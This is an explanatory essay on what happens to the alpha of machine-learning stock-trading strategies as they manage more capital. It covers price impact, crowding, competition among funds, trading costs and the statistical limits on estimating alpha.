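# What happens to the excess returns of machine-learning trading strategies as they manage more capital

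## Alpha, statistical arbitrage and the ways a trade moves prices

Many investment funds choose stocks by statistical rules. A computer searches decades of company accounts and share prices for patterns that came before high or low returns. The fund then buys stocks with the patterns that preceded high returns and sells those with the patterns that preceded low ones. Machine learning has made these searches broader and the rules more complex. Economists call the profit that such a fund earns beyond the normal reward for its risk *alpha*. But when a fund buys an underpriced stock, it pushes the price up, which reduces the profit it can earn from the mispricing. It is not obvious what happens to alpha as these funds manage a growing share of the market, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

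### Alpha and the benchmark model

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, wanted an absolute measure of whether a fund manager could forecast prices. Earlier studies had mostly ranked funds against one another, so that the best of a bad lot looked good. Jensen instead fitted one line to each fund's record:

R − r = α + β(M − r) + u

Here R is the fund's return in a period, r is the return on a riskless asset such as a Treasury bill, M is the return on the whole stock market, and u is noise that averages zero. The number β is how much the fund tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is the intercept, the average return left after accounting for the fund's market risk.

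Suppose Treasury bills pay 3% a year, the market averages 8%, and a fund with a β of 0.8 averages 10%. The market earned 5 points more than bills, so the fund's expected return, given its β, was 0.8 × 5 = 4 points more than bills. It earned 7 points more, so its alpha is 3% a year. Jensen pointed out that picking stocks at random and holding them should give an alpha of about zero. A manager can do worse by spending too much on forecasts that fail.

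An alpha of 3% may also be luck. If the noise term has a standard deviation of 10% a year, it takes about 44 years of data before a 3% alpha is two standard errors above zero. This is a problem for anyone judging a fund, and a bigger one for a trader who has to estimate alpha before trading on it.

Jensen's line contains one source of risk, the market. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French later added company size and the difference between cheap and expensive stocks, and Mark Carhart added momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Such a list of risks is called a *benchmark model*, and an alpha means little unless the model used to measure it is known. Davis (2021), in *The Elasticity of Quantitative Investment*, built thirteen portfolios by published methods, several of them based on machine learning, and ran them on US stocks from 1990 to 2020 using only information available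 at each date. One was a linear rule devised by Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov. It had an alpha of about 33% a year before trading costs when measured against the market alone. Its alpha was −0.2%, statistically no different from zero, when the benchmark was another of the thirteen portfolios, built by a method of Kozak, Nagel and Santosh. Adding the linear rule would therefore have greatly helped an investor who owned only an index fund, but not one who already ran the Kozak portfolio.

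### Statistical arbitrage

Alpha doesn't account for how much returns vary, so investors also use the *Sharpe ratio*, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It is the average return above the riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A fund that beats Treasury bills by 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 14%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If its returns follow a bell curve, it does worse than bills in about three years out of ten. With a ratio of 2, that would happen in about one year out of forty.

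Arbitrage in the strict sense is buying and selling the same thing at two prices for a sure profit. *Statistical arbitrage* is profitable only on average. Davis defines statistical arbitrageurs as investors who seek the highest expected return per unit of volatility, whether or not they hedge out the market's general movements. They do this by making many small bets. The economist Dacheng Xiu, in a lecture covered in Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023), compared this to looking for many single dollars scattered about rather than a $100 bill on the sidewalk. A hundred independent bets, each with a Sharpe ratio of only 0.1, have a ratio of 1 when held together, because their gains and losses partly cancel.

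Xiu and two co-authors have a formal version of this. Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, write the returns of all stocks, over the riskless rate, as

r = α + βγ + βv + u

The term βγ is the normal reward for bearing common risks, βv is the effect of surprises in those risks, and u is the noise peculiar to each stock. Alpha is now the pricing error of a single stock. If the benchmark model implies a price of $100 for a stock that trades at $96, and this gap (the *mispricing*) closes within a year, the holder earns about 4% more than the normal reward for the stock's risk. A trader who knew every α could buy the stocks with positive ones, sell the others short (borrow the shares and sell them) and hedge the common risks. Real traders have to estimate the alphas from past data, in which the noise is much larger than the signal.

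### From company data to orders

A *learning strategy* is a statistical arbitrage strategy whose trading rule comes from past data and changes as new data arrive. Davis built portfolios in the usual way, starting with a table that has a row for each stock and a column for each of 62 *predictors*, which are facts that may help forecast returns, such as profitability or earnings relative to price. Raw values contain extreme outliers, so Davis ranked the stocks on each predictor and rescaled the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. A stock at the twentieth percentile scores −0.3.

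The scores then have to become a portfolio. One way is to forecast each stock's return, and the risks that stocks share, and to compute the best portfolio from those forecasts. Davis's neural network works like this. Most of the other methods skip the forecast and make each stock's weight, the fraction of the fund's capital that goes into it, a direct function of its scores. In the simplest case the weight is just a sum,

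w = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

where the z's are the scores and the b's are numbers chosen for the Sharpe ratio they would have produced in the past. With 62 predictors it is easy to find b's that merely fit the accidents of history. Researchers therefore pull them towards zero, a correction called shrinkage, and often decide how hard to pull by testing on data they held back from the fit. Decision trees replace the sum with something more flexible, at the price of more ways to fit accidents.

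To turn a weight into an order, the fund multiplies the weight by its capital and divides by the share price, which gives the number of shares it wants. The order is the difference between that number and the number it already holds. From time to time the researcher re-estimates the b's on the longer record, as Davis did every ten years.

Prices enter this sequence at the beginning as well as at the end. Fifteen of the 62 predictors contain the current share price. The best known of these is book-to-market, the accounting value of a company's equity divided by its market value. A company with a book value of $1.2 billion and a market value of $1 billion has a ratio of 1.2. If its share price rises by 1%, the ratio drops to about 1.188 and the company slips slightly in the ranking. In Davis's data, a 1% price rise typically lowers the book-to-market score by about 0.0037, on a scale one unit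 wide.

A $1 billion fund that uses only this predictor might set each stock's weight at 1% times its score. Our company scores 0.30, so the fund holds 0.30% of its capital, or $3 million, in the stock. After the price rise, those shares are worth $3.03 million, but the score is 0.2963 and the fund's target holding is only $2.963 million. It sells about $67,000 worth, or 2.2% of its shares. That is a fairly mild response from a fund that held the stock only because it was cheap.

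The response depends on the predictor. Profitability does not contain the share price, so a fund that ranked stocks on profitability alone would keep the same target weight and sell only the 1% or so needed to restore it. A fund that had come to favour stocks trading near their highest price of the past year would want more of the company after the rise, and its buying would push the price up further. This is *feedback*, in which trades change prices and those prices alter later trades. A slower form occurs when the models are refitted, because price rises that the funds caused are then part of the return history and count as evidence that the predictor works.

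### Elasticity, price impact and crowding

The 2.2 in the example is the fund's *demand elasticity* for that stock, the percentage fall in the number of shares an investor wants when the price rises by 1%. An index fund that holds every stock in proportion to its market value has an elasticity of zero. When a stock's price rises, its weight in the fund and its weight in the index rise equally, so the fund doesn't need to trade.

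*Price impact* is the change in price that a purchase or sale of a given size causes, and it is the inverse of elasticity across all the investors in the market. Every buyer needs a seller, so the price has to rise until existing holders have parted with enough shares. If a tiny rise is enough to make them sell, impact is small. Davis works through the case of a fairly priced company in which buyers, for reasons that have nothing to do with its business, take up 10% of the shares. The price moves by roughly 10% divided by the elasticity:

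| Elasticity of the other investors | Price rise when buyers take 10% of the shares |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.01% |
| 1.6 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 33% |

The figure of 900 describes how a textbook investor would respond to a price change. Davis estimates that a 1% fall in a stock's price raises its expected return over the following month by 0.048 percentage points. An investor who treated that relation as certain and held a small position in each of about 3,500 stocks should respond by buying an enormous amount of the stock that fell. Empirical estimates run from about 0.3 to 1.6, so the textbook figure is roughly 560 to 3,000 times as large.

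The estimated impact is even larger for the market as a whole, presumably because investors find it easier to swap one stock for a similar one than to swap stocks for something else. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that a dollar moved into US stocks raises their total value by about $5. Van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu (2025), in *Rethinking Volume*, exclude round trips, in which investors buy and soon sell again, and find little lasting trade despite large swings in prices. They argue that investors either mostly agree with one another or respond little to prices.

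An institution's elasticity, however, depends on how others trade. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, found that an institution trades more aggressively when the traders around it are less aggressive, and that this reaction offsets two-thirds of the original change. If institutions also trade less aggressively when those around them are more aggressive, adding a new group of price-sensitive funds would raise the market's total elasticity by less than the funds' own trading suggests.

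Dividing by the elasticity makes impact proportional to size, but for the orders a fund sends, impact is usually found to grow with the square root of the amount traded. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that this pattern holds in stocks, futures and options. An order four times as large then moves the price twice as far, and the total cost of that impact is eight times as high. Some of the price movement is temporary. The same review cites Coval and Stafford (2007), who showed that when mutual funds faced heavy withdrawals, the stocks they held in common came under price pressure that later reversed.

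Those funds suffered from *crowding*, which means many investors hold similar positions for similar reasons. Price impact adds up across funds, but each fund sees only its own orders. If ten funds each buy 1% of a company's shares, and the elasticity of everyone else is 1, the price rises by about 10%, while each fund would have expected 1% based on its own trade.

### Four quantities that go by the name of alpha

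Writers use "alpha" for four different quantities, which can move in opposite directions. The *return before costs* is the return a strategy earns in a test on historical prices. *Net alpha* is the return left after trading costs, including the price impact of the fund's own trades. *Dollar profit* is net alpha times the capital invested. The *remaining mispricing* is the price gap that other traders could still exploit.

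Suppose a fund finds a basket of stocks priced 4% too low, and the gap will close within a year. Each $1 billion the fund invests raises the basket's price by 0.5%. Because it buys gradually, it pays on average half of the final rise. For simplicity, the example assumes that the fund can sell at full value without further cost.

| Capital | Return before costs | Net alpha | Dollar profit | Remaining mispricing |
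|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 3.75% | $37.5 million | 3.5% too low |
| $4 billion | 4% | 3% | $120 million | 2% too low |
| $8 billion | 4% | 2% | $160 million | none |
| $10 billion | 4% | 1.5% | $150 million | 1% too high |

The return before costs stays the same as the fund grows, because the historical prices don't reflect the fund's orders. Net alpha falls as the fund grows, but dollar profit rises until the fund reaches $8 billion. The size at which profit peaks is one definition of a strategy's *capacity*. At that size the fund still earns 2%, but a new entrant would find no mispricing left to trade on. Beyond that size, the fund's own trades create a mispricing in the opposite direction.

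Peter Lynch's career at Fidelity's Magellan fund had the same shape, as Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, recount. In his first five years Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five the margin was 0.2% a month, on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. Judged by the percentage, his early success looks like luck that ran out. In dollars, his monthly gain over the benchmark went from under $1 million to over $20 million. (Berk and van Binsbergen use "gross" and "net" for returns before and after the manager's fees, which is a different line from the one between returns before and after trading costs.)

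Heavy selling by outsiders can also increase the mispricing while causing losses for the funds that already own the basket. If the selling pushes the basket's price to 8% below its value, a new buyer has more to gain than before.

Economists disagree about how more capital affects alpha and mispricing. The traditional view is that money flows into a profitable strategy until an additional dollar earns no excess return. Both Davis and Da et al. give reasons to think that learning strategies leave most alpha in place, because traders who must estimate it from noisy data bet too cautiously to remove it. Alternatively, funds with similar models may enlarge mispricing before it reverses, as they crowd into the same stocks and later have to exit together. Finally, traders whose programs learn from experience how their own orders move prices may come to trade less aggressively, which preserves profits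 they would otherwise compete away.

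## The view that capital competes alpha away

Jensen and later researchers found little sign that mutual funds beat an index on average, and a fund's past results predicted its future ones poorly. Yet investors move money into last year's winners, and the managers earn high fees. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that these facts could arise if many managers are skilled and every investor is rational. Many researchers had put good results down to luck and questioned whether the investors who chased them were rational.

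### Money follows skill until it no longer pays

In Berk and Green's model, a manager's trades earn R = α + u above the benchmark before costs, where u is luck. Nobody knows α, not even the manager, so everyone estimates it from the fund's record. Trading q dollars costs C(q), which grows faster than q because larger trades move prices more. The manager also charges a fee f, a fixed fraction of the money in the fund. The investors' return above the benchmark is then

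r = R − C(q)/q − f

Investors put money into funds with positive expected excess returns and withdraw it from funds with negative ones. Money stops flowing into or out of a fund when its expected excess return reaches zero.

Suppose everyone's best estimate of α is 6%, and each $1 billion the manager trades lowers the return on all the money traded by 1 point. Trading $2 billion then earns 4% above the index, or $80 million, trading $3 billion earns 3%, or $90 million, and trading $4 billion earns 2%, or $80 million. The manager therefore stops at $3 billion. But with a fee of 1.5%, investors keep sending money until the fund holds $6 billion, and the manager puts the extra $3 billion in an index. The fees come to $90 million, which is everything the active half earned above the index, so investors are left with the return on the index.

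Suppose the active positions return 20 percentage points more than expected in the fund's first year. Given the uncertainty that Berk and Green fitted to American funds, investors would raise their estimate of α from 6% to about 7.7%. They would add money until the fund reached about $9.8 billion, when its larger size would offset the higher α and they would again expect nothing above the benchmark. The manager's pay would grow to about $147 million.

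Berk and Green set the model's remaining parameters to match how long funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. In the fitted model, the average manager has an α of 6.5%, and about 80% of managers can beat their fee on the first dollar they manage. Berk and Green fitted the model by eye, so it is stronger evidence that skill could be common than that it is common. Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model mishandles what happens when gains and losses push a fund away from its best size, and he proposes a different model to explain the same flows.

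Even in Berk and Green's model, the active $3 billion still earns 3%, and the manager collects it. Alpha survives there because only the manager has the idea, but machine-learning strategies mostly search public data, where rivals can find the same patterns.

### Why some profit has to remain

If rivals removed all mispricing, none of them could pay for the research that found it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, developed this idea into a theory of how much mispricing should remain. Their market has one risky asset, whose payoff is the sum of a part that research can reveal and a part that nobody can foresee. Anyone can pay a cost c to learn the first part. The others try to infer it from the price, but they can't do so exactly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

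As more people pay for research, their trades make the price more accurate. Those who didn't pay can then learn more from the price for free, and the advantage of the informed shrinks. People stop paying when research is worth exactly what it costs. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", and for their main example they give its size:

share of the research that the price fails to reflect = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

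Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the variance of the part of the asset's return that research reveals divided by the variance of the part it doesn't. If ac is 0.01 and n is 0.1, the price fails to reflect about 20% of what research could reveal. If the cost of research halves, that share falls to about 10%.

The formula doesn't contain the amount of random trading, because more random trading makes research more profitable, and more people then pay for it until the price is as accurate as before. On this theory, mispricing should shrink if machine learning makes research cheaper or better.

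### From one fund to many

Suppose several funds have found the 6% alpha from the earlier example, which falls by 1 point for every $1 billion traded. Assume for now that they all pay the same final price, so their net alpha equals the mispricing that remains.

A fund that trades x billion while its rivals trade y billion earns 6 − x − y percent on x. Adding a little more capital raises its profit as long as 6 − y − 2x is above zero. With five identical funds, y is 4x, so each fund stops at $1 billion. Together they trade $5 billion, alpha is down to 1%, and each fund earns $10 million. If they agreed to trade only $3 billion in total, they would share $90 million instead of $50 million. But a fund that trades more keeps all of the extra income, while the other four bear most of the loss from the fall in alpha. If anyone can put money into the strategy without limit, the total reaches $6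 billion and alpha falls to zero.

The general case works the same way. If alpha starts at α and each $1 billion lowers it by b, each of N funds trades α/(b(N+1)) billion. The total is N/(N+1) of the amount that would remove alpha completely, and

alpha left = α/(N+1)

So one fund leaves half the alpha, five leave a sixth and twenty leave a twenty-first. Economists call this Cournot competition. In *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal (2021) applied it to funds that trade on how fast companies' assets grow. They used data on US stocks from 1980 to 2017 and a more realistic model of trading costs. In their model, going from one investor to twenty doubled the total investment and cut the total profit to a fifth. The simple formula gives 1.9 times the investment and 18% of the profit.

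Research costs limit how many funds enter. With N funds, each earns $360 million divided by (N+1)² before research costs. If research costs each fund $10 million a year, five funds can just cover it. A sixth would reduce each fund's earnings to $7.3 million, so it stays out. More generally, funds stop entering when the remaining alpha is about √(bF), where F is the yearly cost of research. This level doesn't depend on the starting alpha. If the starting alpha had been 12% instead of 6%, eleven funds would have entered and 1% would still be left.

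This is a strong case against expecting high alpha from a strategy that many funds can copy, but it depends on how trading moves prices.

### When impact grows with the square root of size

Researchers usually write the square-root rule for single orders as

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number traded in the whole market that day, and Y is a constant of about 1. If a stock's daily volatility is 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.2%. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, add that orders from different institutions on the same day act like one order of their combined size. Rival funds therefore share the cost here too.

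Suppose alpha falls by k√X when funds trade X billion in total. A fund that trades x earns x(α − k√X), and it stops when

α − k√X − kx/(2√X) = 0

With N identical funds, x is X/N, and the condition becomes k√X × (1 + 1/(2N)) = α. Solving for what remains gives

alpha left = α/(2N+1)

Under the second rule, a single fund keeps a third of the alpha, compared with half under the first. Each additional billion moves the price less than the last, so the fund has less reason to stop growing early. The table starts from an alpha of 6% and sets k so that the first $1 billion lowers alpha by 1 percentage point under both rules.

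| Number of funds | Total traded, linear impact | Alpha left | Total traded, square-root impact | Alpha left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | 3% | $16 billion | 2% |
| 5 | $5 billion | 1% | $29.8 billion | 0.55% |
| 20 | $5.7 billion | 0.29% | $34.3 billion | 0.15% |
| Unlimited | $6 billion | 0% | $36 billion | 0% |

Competition removes alpha under both rules, slightly faster under the square-root one, but the amount of capital needed to remove it differs by a factor of six. A fund that measured its costs on $1 billion and extrapolated linearly would greatly underestimate the strategy's capacity.

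The evidence for the square-root rule has become very good. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They modelled price impact as proportional to order size raised to some exponent, and estimated that exponent 2,299 times, once for each heavily traded stock in each of two periods. The average was 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated data with a true exponent of exactly 0.5, so the shortfall comes from the method. Across 1,293 individual traders, the average was 0.493. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the rule on Apple shares over 178 trading days and found that a square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. That test covered only one stock, and because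 the data didn't identify traders, he had to guess which trades belonged to the same order.

Bucci and colleagues found that the rule holds for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume, and that the relationship is closer to linear for smaller orders. The review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that Zarinelli and colleagues found a logarithmic curve fit better once they accounted for the duration of orders.

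Nobody has settled why the square-root rule holds. In Albert Kyle's textbook model, traders move prices because others suspect them of knowing something, and impact grows in proportion to order size. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, shuffled the trader identities in the Tokyo data to create artificial orders out of unrelated trades. These had the same impact as real orders, so they argue that the market responds to volume and not to what the trader knows. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, instead derives the rule from the fact that price changes are hard to predict, and would be equally so without any given investor's trades. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that this would require other traders to work out which anonymous trades came from the same investor. They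 add that, on one reading, Bonart's argument implies that an isolated order should not follow the rule, which doesn't seem to fit the data they know of.

For alpha, the harder question is whether a rule measured on orders that take minutes or hours applies to positions that funds build over weeks. *Price Impact* (2009) concludes that a linear and permanent effect may be a fair description, but only after averaging over days. DeMiguel and colleagues use a cost model with both a linear and a square-root term, fitted to 19 years of trades by a large manager. For a portfolio based on book-to-market, they estimate capacity (the size at which price impact uses up the whole return) at $34.6 billion and the most profitable size at $16.5 billion. That is 48% of capacity, between the 50% of the linear rule and the 44% of the square-root rule. Their capacity estimates range from $76 billion for a portfolio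 based on gross profitability to zero for some other predictors.

### Temporary and lasting impact

In the account so far, all the price movement that added to the funds' trading costs also corrected the price. In practice, much of that movement disappears after the order is complete. Bucci and colleagues followed about 8 million institutional orders in US stocks from 2007 to 2010. By the end of the day, the impact had fallen to about two-thirds of its peak. After adjusting for institutions' tendency to continue the same trade on later days, they estimate that about a third of the peak remains after some 50 days. The data are noisy at that horizon, and one of their fits is consistent with no remaining impact.

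A fund can therefore pay a lot to trade and still leave most of the mispricing in place. Say a stock is 4% too cheap and a fund's order pushes the price up by 1% at the peak. Under the square-root rule, the fund pays on average about 0.67% more than the starting price. If a third of the peak impact lasts, the price ends up only 0.33% higher than it started, which leaves most of the original gap for the next buyer.

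It also changes how much rivals hurt each other. Suppose that impact is linear again and that the five funds trade at different times. Each pays for its own impact in full, but only the share s of its rivals' impact that lasts. The same reasoning as before gives a net alpha of α/(2 + s(N−1)). For five funds and an alpha of 6%:

| Share of impact that lasts | Total traded | Net alpha | Remaining mispricing |
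|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 3% | 6% |
| A third | $9 billion | 1.8% | 3% |
| All | $5 billion | 1% | 1% |

If no price impact lasted, a hundred funds could each earn 3% without reducing one another's returns, as long as they didn't trade at the same moment. If only some of the impact lasts, enough funds will still eventually bring net alpha close to zero, but this takes more funds and more money than under the N-fund formula from the previous sections, which assumes that all of it lasts.

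The lasting share of price impact is hard to measure because good traders buy what is about to rise, so a price that stays up after a purchase may have risen without it. Gomes and Waelbroeck, cited in the review *Market Impact* (2022), separated trades made on information from trades made for other reasons, such as a need for cash. After ten days, about two-thirds of the impact of the informed trades remained, and almost none of the impact of the others. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026), a study of the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, large orders that other traders could see in advance had kept 65% of their impact shortly afterwards, against 79% for hidden orders. The study attributes the difference to traders with private information preferring to hide their orders. If so, part of the lasting third that Bucci and colleagues found reflects good forecasting, and the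 funds' own trades correct prices by less than that.

The distinction matters most for funds that trade often. A fund that replaces its whole portfolio every month and loses 0.25% on each purchase and each sale pays 6% a year, which would use up the entire alpha in the example. If the impact is temporary, the mispricing is still there at the end of the year.

### What trading costs do to machine-learning portfolios

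Many machine-learning strategies trade about this often. Researchers usually train a model to predict next month's return, buy the stocks with the best forecasts and sell those with the worst. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) examines where the profits come from when such strategies use deep learning. Much of the profit came from stocks that are hard to arbitrage. It fell considerably without the smallest companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced it further, because the strategies traded so much and sometimes took extreme positions. The methods did find mispriced stocks, but much of the mispricing was in stocks and periods where a large fund can't profit much from it.

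Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba tested whether slower trading in larger companies would help, and reached a similar result. According to Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies*, they trained several models on 153 company characteristics, using US data from 1972 to 2020. Strategies based on monthly forecasts had about twice the alpha of those based on yearly ones, but they also cost more to run. For yearly forecasts in big companies, which make up 90% of the market by value, the models' alpha over the last two decades ranged from −3.66% to −0.36% a year against a six-factor benchmark. In a newer paper, covered in CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* (2026), Janisch, Dreyer and colleagues also find that the gains are concentrated in small, illiquid stocks, even before costs.

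These results fit the view that capital has already competed away the alpha available to large funds. They would look the same if large companies' stocks had never offered much alpha, so they aren't enough to establish that capital was the cause.

Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, tested how trading costs would affect a large investor. (This is Theis Jensen, not the author of the 1968 study.) They modeled an investor who trades roughly the 1,000 largest US stocks and whose wealth reaches $10 billion by 2020, and they tested each method from 1981 to 2020 on data it had not trained on. They assumed that price impact is linear in trade size, so the cost of a trade grows with the square of its size. In their example, buying $1 million of a stock raises its price from $100 to $102. The investor pays $101 on average, which makes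 the trading cost $10,000. For a $2 million purchase, the trading cost is $40,000.

The table shows the results that Jensen and colleagues report for four methods. The costs are a share of the investor's wealth per year.

| Method | Sharpe ratio before costs | Trading costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the best forecasts, sell the worst | 1.10 | 197% | −11.87 |
| Forecast next month's return, then limit costs | 1.36 | 2.4% | 1.11 |
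| Forecast returns at many horizons, then limit costs | 1.33 | 1.4% | 1.16 |
| Learn the portfolio directly, with costs included | 1.43 | 0.8% | 1.38 |

No real fund would pay trading costs of 197% of its capital a year. The figure comes from applying a textbook method to $10 billion as if trading were free, and a square-root rule would have given a lower figure. But the method returned only 17% before costs, so it would have lost money even if costs had been far lower.

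### The reply that better training raises capacity

The last row of the table is the main reply to the pessimistic studies. Training a model to predict next month's return doesn't take into account whether a large fund can use the forecast. The model therefore relies heavily on patterns such as short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to bounce back, which fade quickly and are strongest in small stocks. Limiting the trades afterwards helps, but the forecasts are still based on patterns that are poorly suited to a large fund.

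Jensen and colleagues instead choose the portfolio rule that would have given the highest value of

return − trading costs − penalty for risk

over the past. Each month the investor moves part of the way from the current portfolio towards a target. The target takes account of expected returns many months ahead, since the investor will hold most positions for a while. Investors with more money move more slowly and give more weight to patterns that last. With costs included in this way, value and quality matter most and short-term reversal hardly matters. The resulting Sharpe ratio after costs is about 20% higher than that of the best rival method. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz*, also find that training the forecasts and the portfolio together beats doing one after the other.

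This reply rebuts the claim that machine learning only works on paper. But Jensen and colleagues prove that as an investor's wealth grows, the amount invested in risky stocks approaches a fixed maximum, and the rest stays in the riskless asset. They study one investor at a time, trading against historical prices, so their results don't account for rivals who have trained similar models.

Rivals matter because cheaper trading does not protect alpha from competition. Suppose better training halves the impact in the original example, so that each $1 billion lowers alpha by half a point. A single fund can now trade $6 billion instead of $3 billion and earns $180 million instead of $90 million. But five funds still leave a sixth of the alpha, because b doesn't appear in α/(N+1). They just trade $10 billion to get there instead of $5 billion. The higher profits also attract more funds. If research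 still costs $10 million a year, seven funds can now cover it instead of five, and the alpha left falls from 1% to 0.75%. (Funds that trade on different signals can offset some of one another's trades, which also raises capacity.)

All of these calculations assume that each fund knows α. A fund that has to estimate it from noisy returns may stop long before the profits run out.

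## The view that learning strategies leave most alpha in place

Da and colleagues argue that the difficulty of estimating alpha can by itself leave most mispricing in place, however much capital investors devote to finding it. Davis reaches a similar conclusion from measurements showing that published strategies change their holdings little when a price changes.

### Weak and rare alphas

Suppose a stock has an alpha of 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year, and the company-specific part of its return has a standard deviation of 10% a month. If we estimate alpha as the stock's average return over ten years, less the normal reward for risk, the standard error is 10%/√120, or about 0.9% a month. The true alpha is only about half that, so ten years of returns barely distinguish this stock from one with no alpha.

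Da and colleagues describe alphas as *weak* when they are no larger than the errors in estimating them, and *rare* when only a small fraction of stocks have one. In their main example there are N stocks. A fraction ρ of them have an alpha of either +μ or −μ, with equal probability, and the rest have none. Every stock has noise with a standard deviation of σ. A trader who knew all the alphas could earn a Sharpe ratio of

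S* = (μ/σ) × √(ρN)

This is the *perfect-knowledge* Sharpe ratio. If 300 of 3,000 stocks have an alpha of 0.5% a month, the ratio is 0.05 × √300 = 0.87 a month, or 0.87 × √12 = 3.0 a year. A fund with that annual ratio would earn less than Treasury bills in about one year out of 700.

Now suppose the trader has only ten years of returns to go on, and weights each stock by its estimated alpha. Most of the portfolio then consists of the 2,700 stocks with no alpha, which the trader bought or sold because of past luck. Its Sharpe ratio is about

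S*² / √(S*² + N/T)

where T is the number of months of data and the ratios are monthly. N/T is the contribution of noise. In the example it is 25, against 0.75 for S*², and the Sharpe ratio drops from 3.0 to about 0.5 a year.

### Why better methods don't close the gap

The trader can do better than take the estimates at face value. Stocks with very high estimated alphas are disproportionately those that were lucky, so their estimates are too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and there is a neat correction for it, known as Tweedie's formula. If x is a stock's estimated alpha divided by its volatility, the best guess of the true value is

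x + (1/T) × (slope of log p at x)

where p(x) describes how common estimates of size x are among all the stocks. Large positive estimates are less common than small ones, so the slope there is negative and the guess moves down towards zero. If noise alone could explain the whole spread of estimates, every guess becomes exactly zero. In the example, a stock that beat its benchmark by 2% a month for ten years has an expected alpha of only about 0.06% a month.

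Da and colleagues prove that, in a large market that follows their model, no strategy that hedges common risks and relies on past data can beat one built on these corrected estimates. They also show how to compute the correction without knowing whether alphas are weak or strong. The limit applies to neural networks and decision trees as well as to simple averages.

The limit depends on how the alphas are spread out. The table applies their formulas to three markets, each with 3,000 stocks and ten years of data. A trader with perfect knowledge would earn the same Sharpe ratio in all three.

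| Stocks with an alpha | Size of alpha, per month | Alpha divided by its standard error | Perfect knowledge | Raw estimates | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 2.8 |

A good method finds three stocks with enormous alphas and ignores the rest, but when 300 stocks have small alphas, the best method does hardly better than the crude one, because nothing in the data separates those stocks from the others. The gap closes only if the typical alpha, measured in standard errors, is well above √(2 ln(1/ρ)), where ρ is the share of stocks that have an alpha. That threshold is 2.1 if one stock in ten has an alpha and 3.7 if one in a thousand does. Rarer alphas have to be stronger because more stocks without an alpha appear to have one by luck.

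More data makes alpha easier to distinguish from zero, but only slowly. In the first market, the typical alpha would reach even 2.1 standard errors only after about 150 years of returns, and few companies keep the same alpha for that long.

### What unlimited capital would do

Suppose traders with unlimited capital move every price until their best estimate of the stock's alpha is zero. In this model, their trading reduces the average squared alpha by a fraction equal to

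(best achievable Sharpe ratio / perfect-knowledge Sharpe ratio)²

In the three markets in the table, trading removes about 3%, 6% and 90% of the squared mispricing. In the first market, the traders correct a little of the true mispricing but also create some by mistaking luck for mispricing in fairly priced stocks. Afterwards, nobody can expect to profit from another trade, even though 97% of the squared mispricing remains.

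Berk and Green's investors also stop adding money when they expect no further excess return. But they estimate one fund's alpha, and their estimate improves every year, whereas a trader in thousands of stocks must estimate thousands of alphas with little data on each. Da and colleagues expect traders to stop even sooner, once the achievable Sharpe ratio only just compensates them for the risk.

The argument is weaker as a claim about the past. Strong alphas are easy to find, so competition would have removed them first, and Da and colleagues give competition as a reason why alphas are small. Capital may therefore have already removed most of the alpha that once existed, even if it cannot remove most of what is left.

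How a strategy learns also matters, because a fund that repeats a short-lived trade thousands of times a year gets evidence much faster than one that waits for each stock's average return to emerge. Da and colleagues mention a deep-learning strategy by Guijarro-Ordonez, Pelger and Zanotti that earned a high Sharpe ratio from price reversals over days and weeks, but their own estimates don't cover such trading.

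### The evidence from US stocks

Da and colleagues tested their theory on monthly US stock returns from 1965 to 2020. Their benchmark model explained returns with 16 company characteristics, such as size and momentum, and 11 industry groups. It accounted for about 8% of the differences between stocks' returns in an average month. They estimated each stock's alpha by averaging the part of its monthly return that the model didn't explain.

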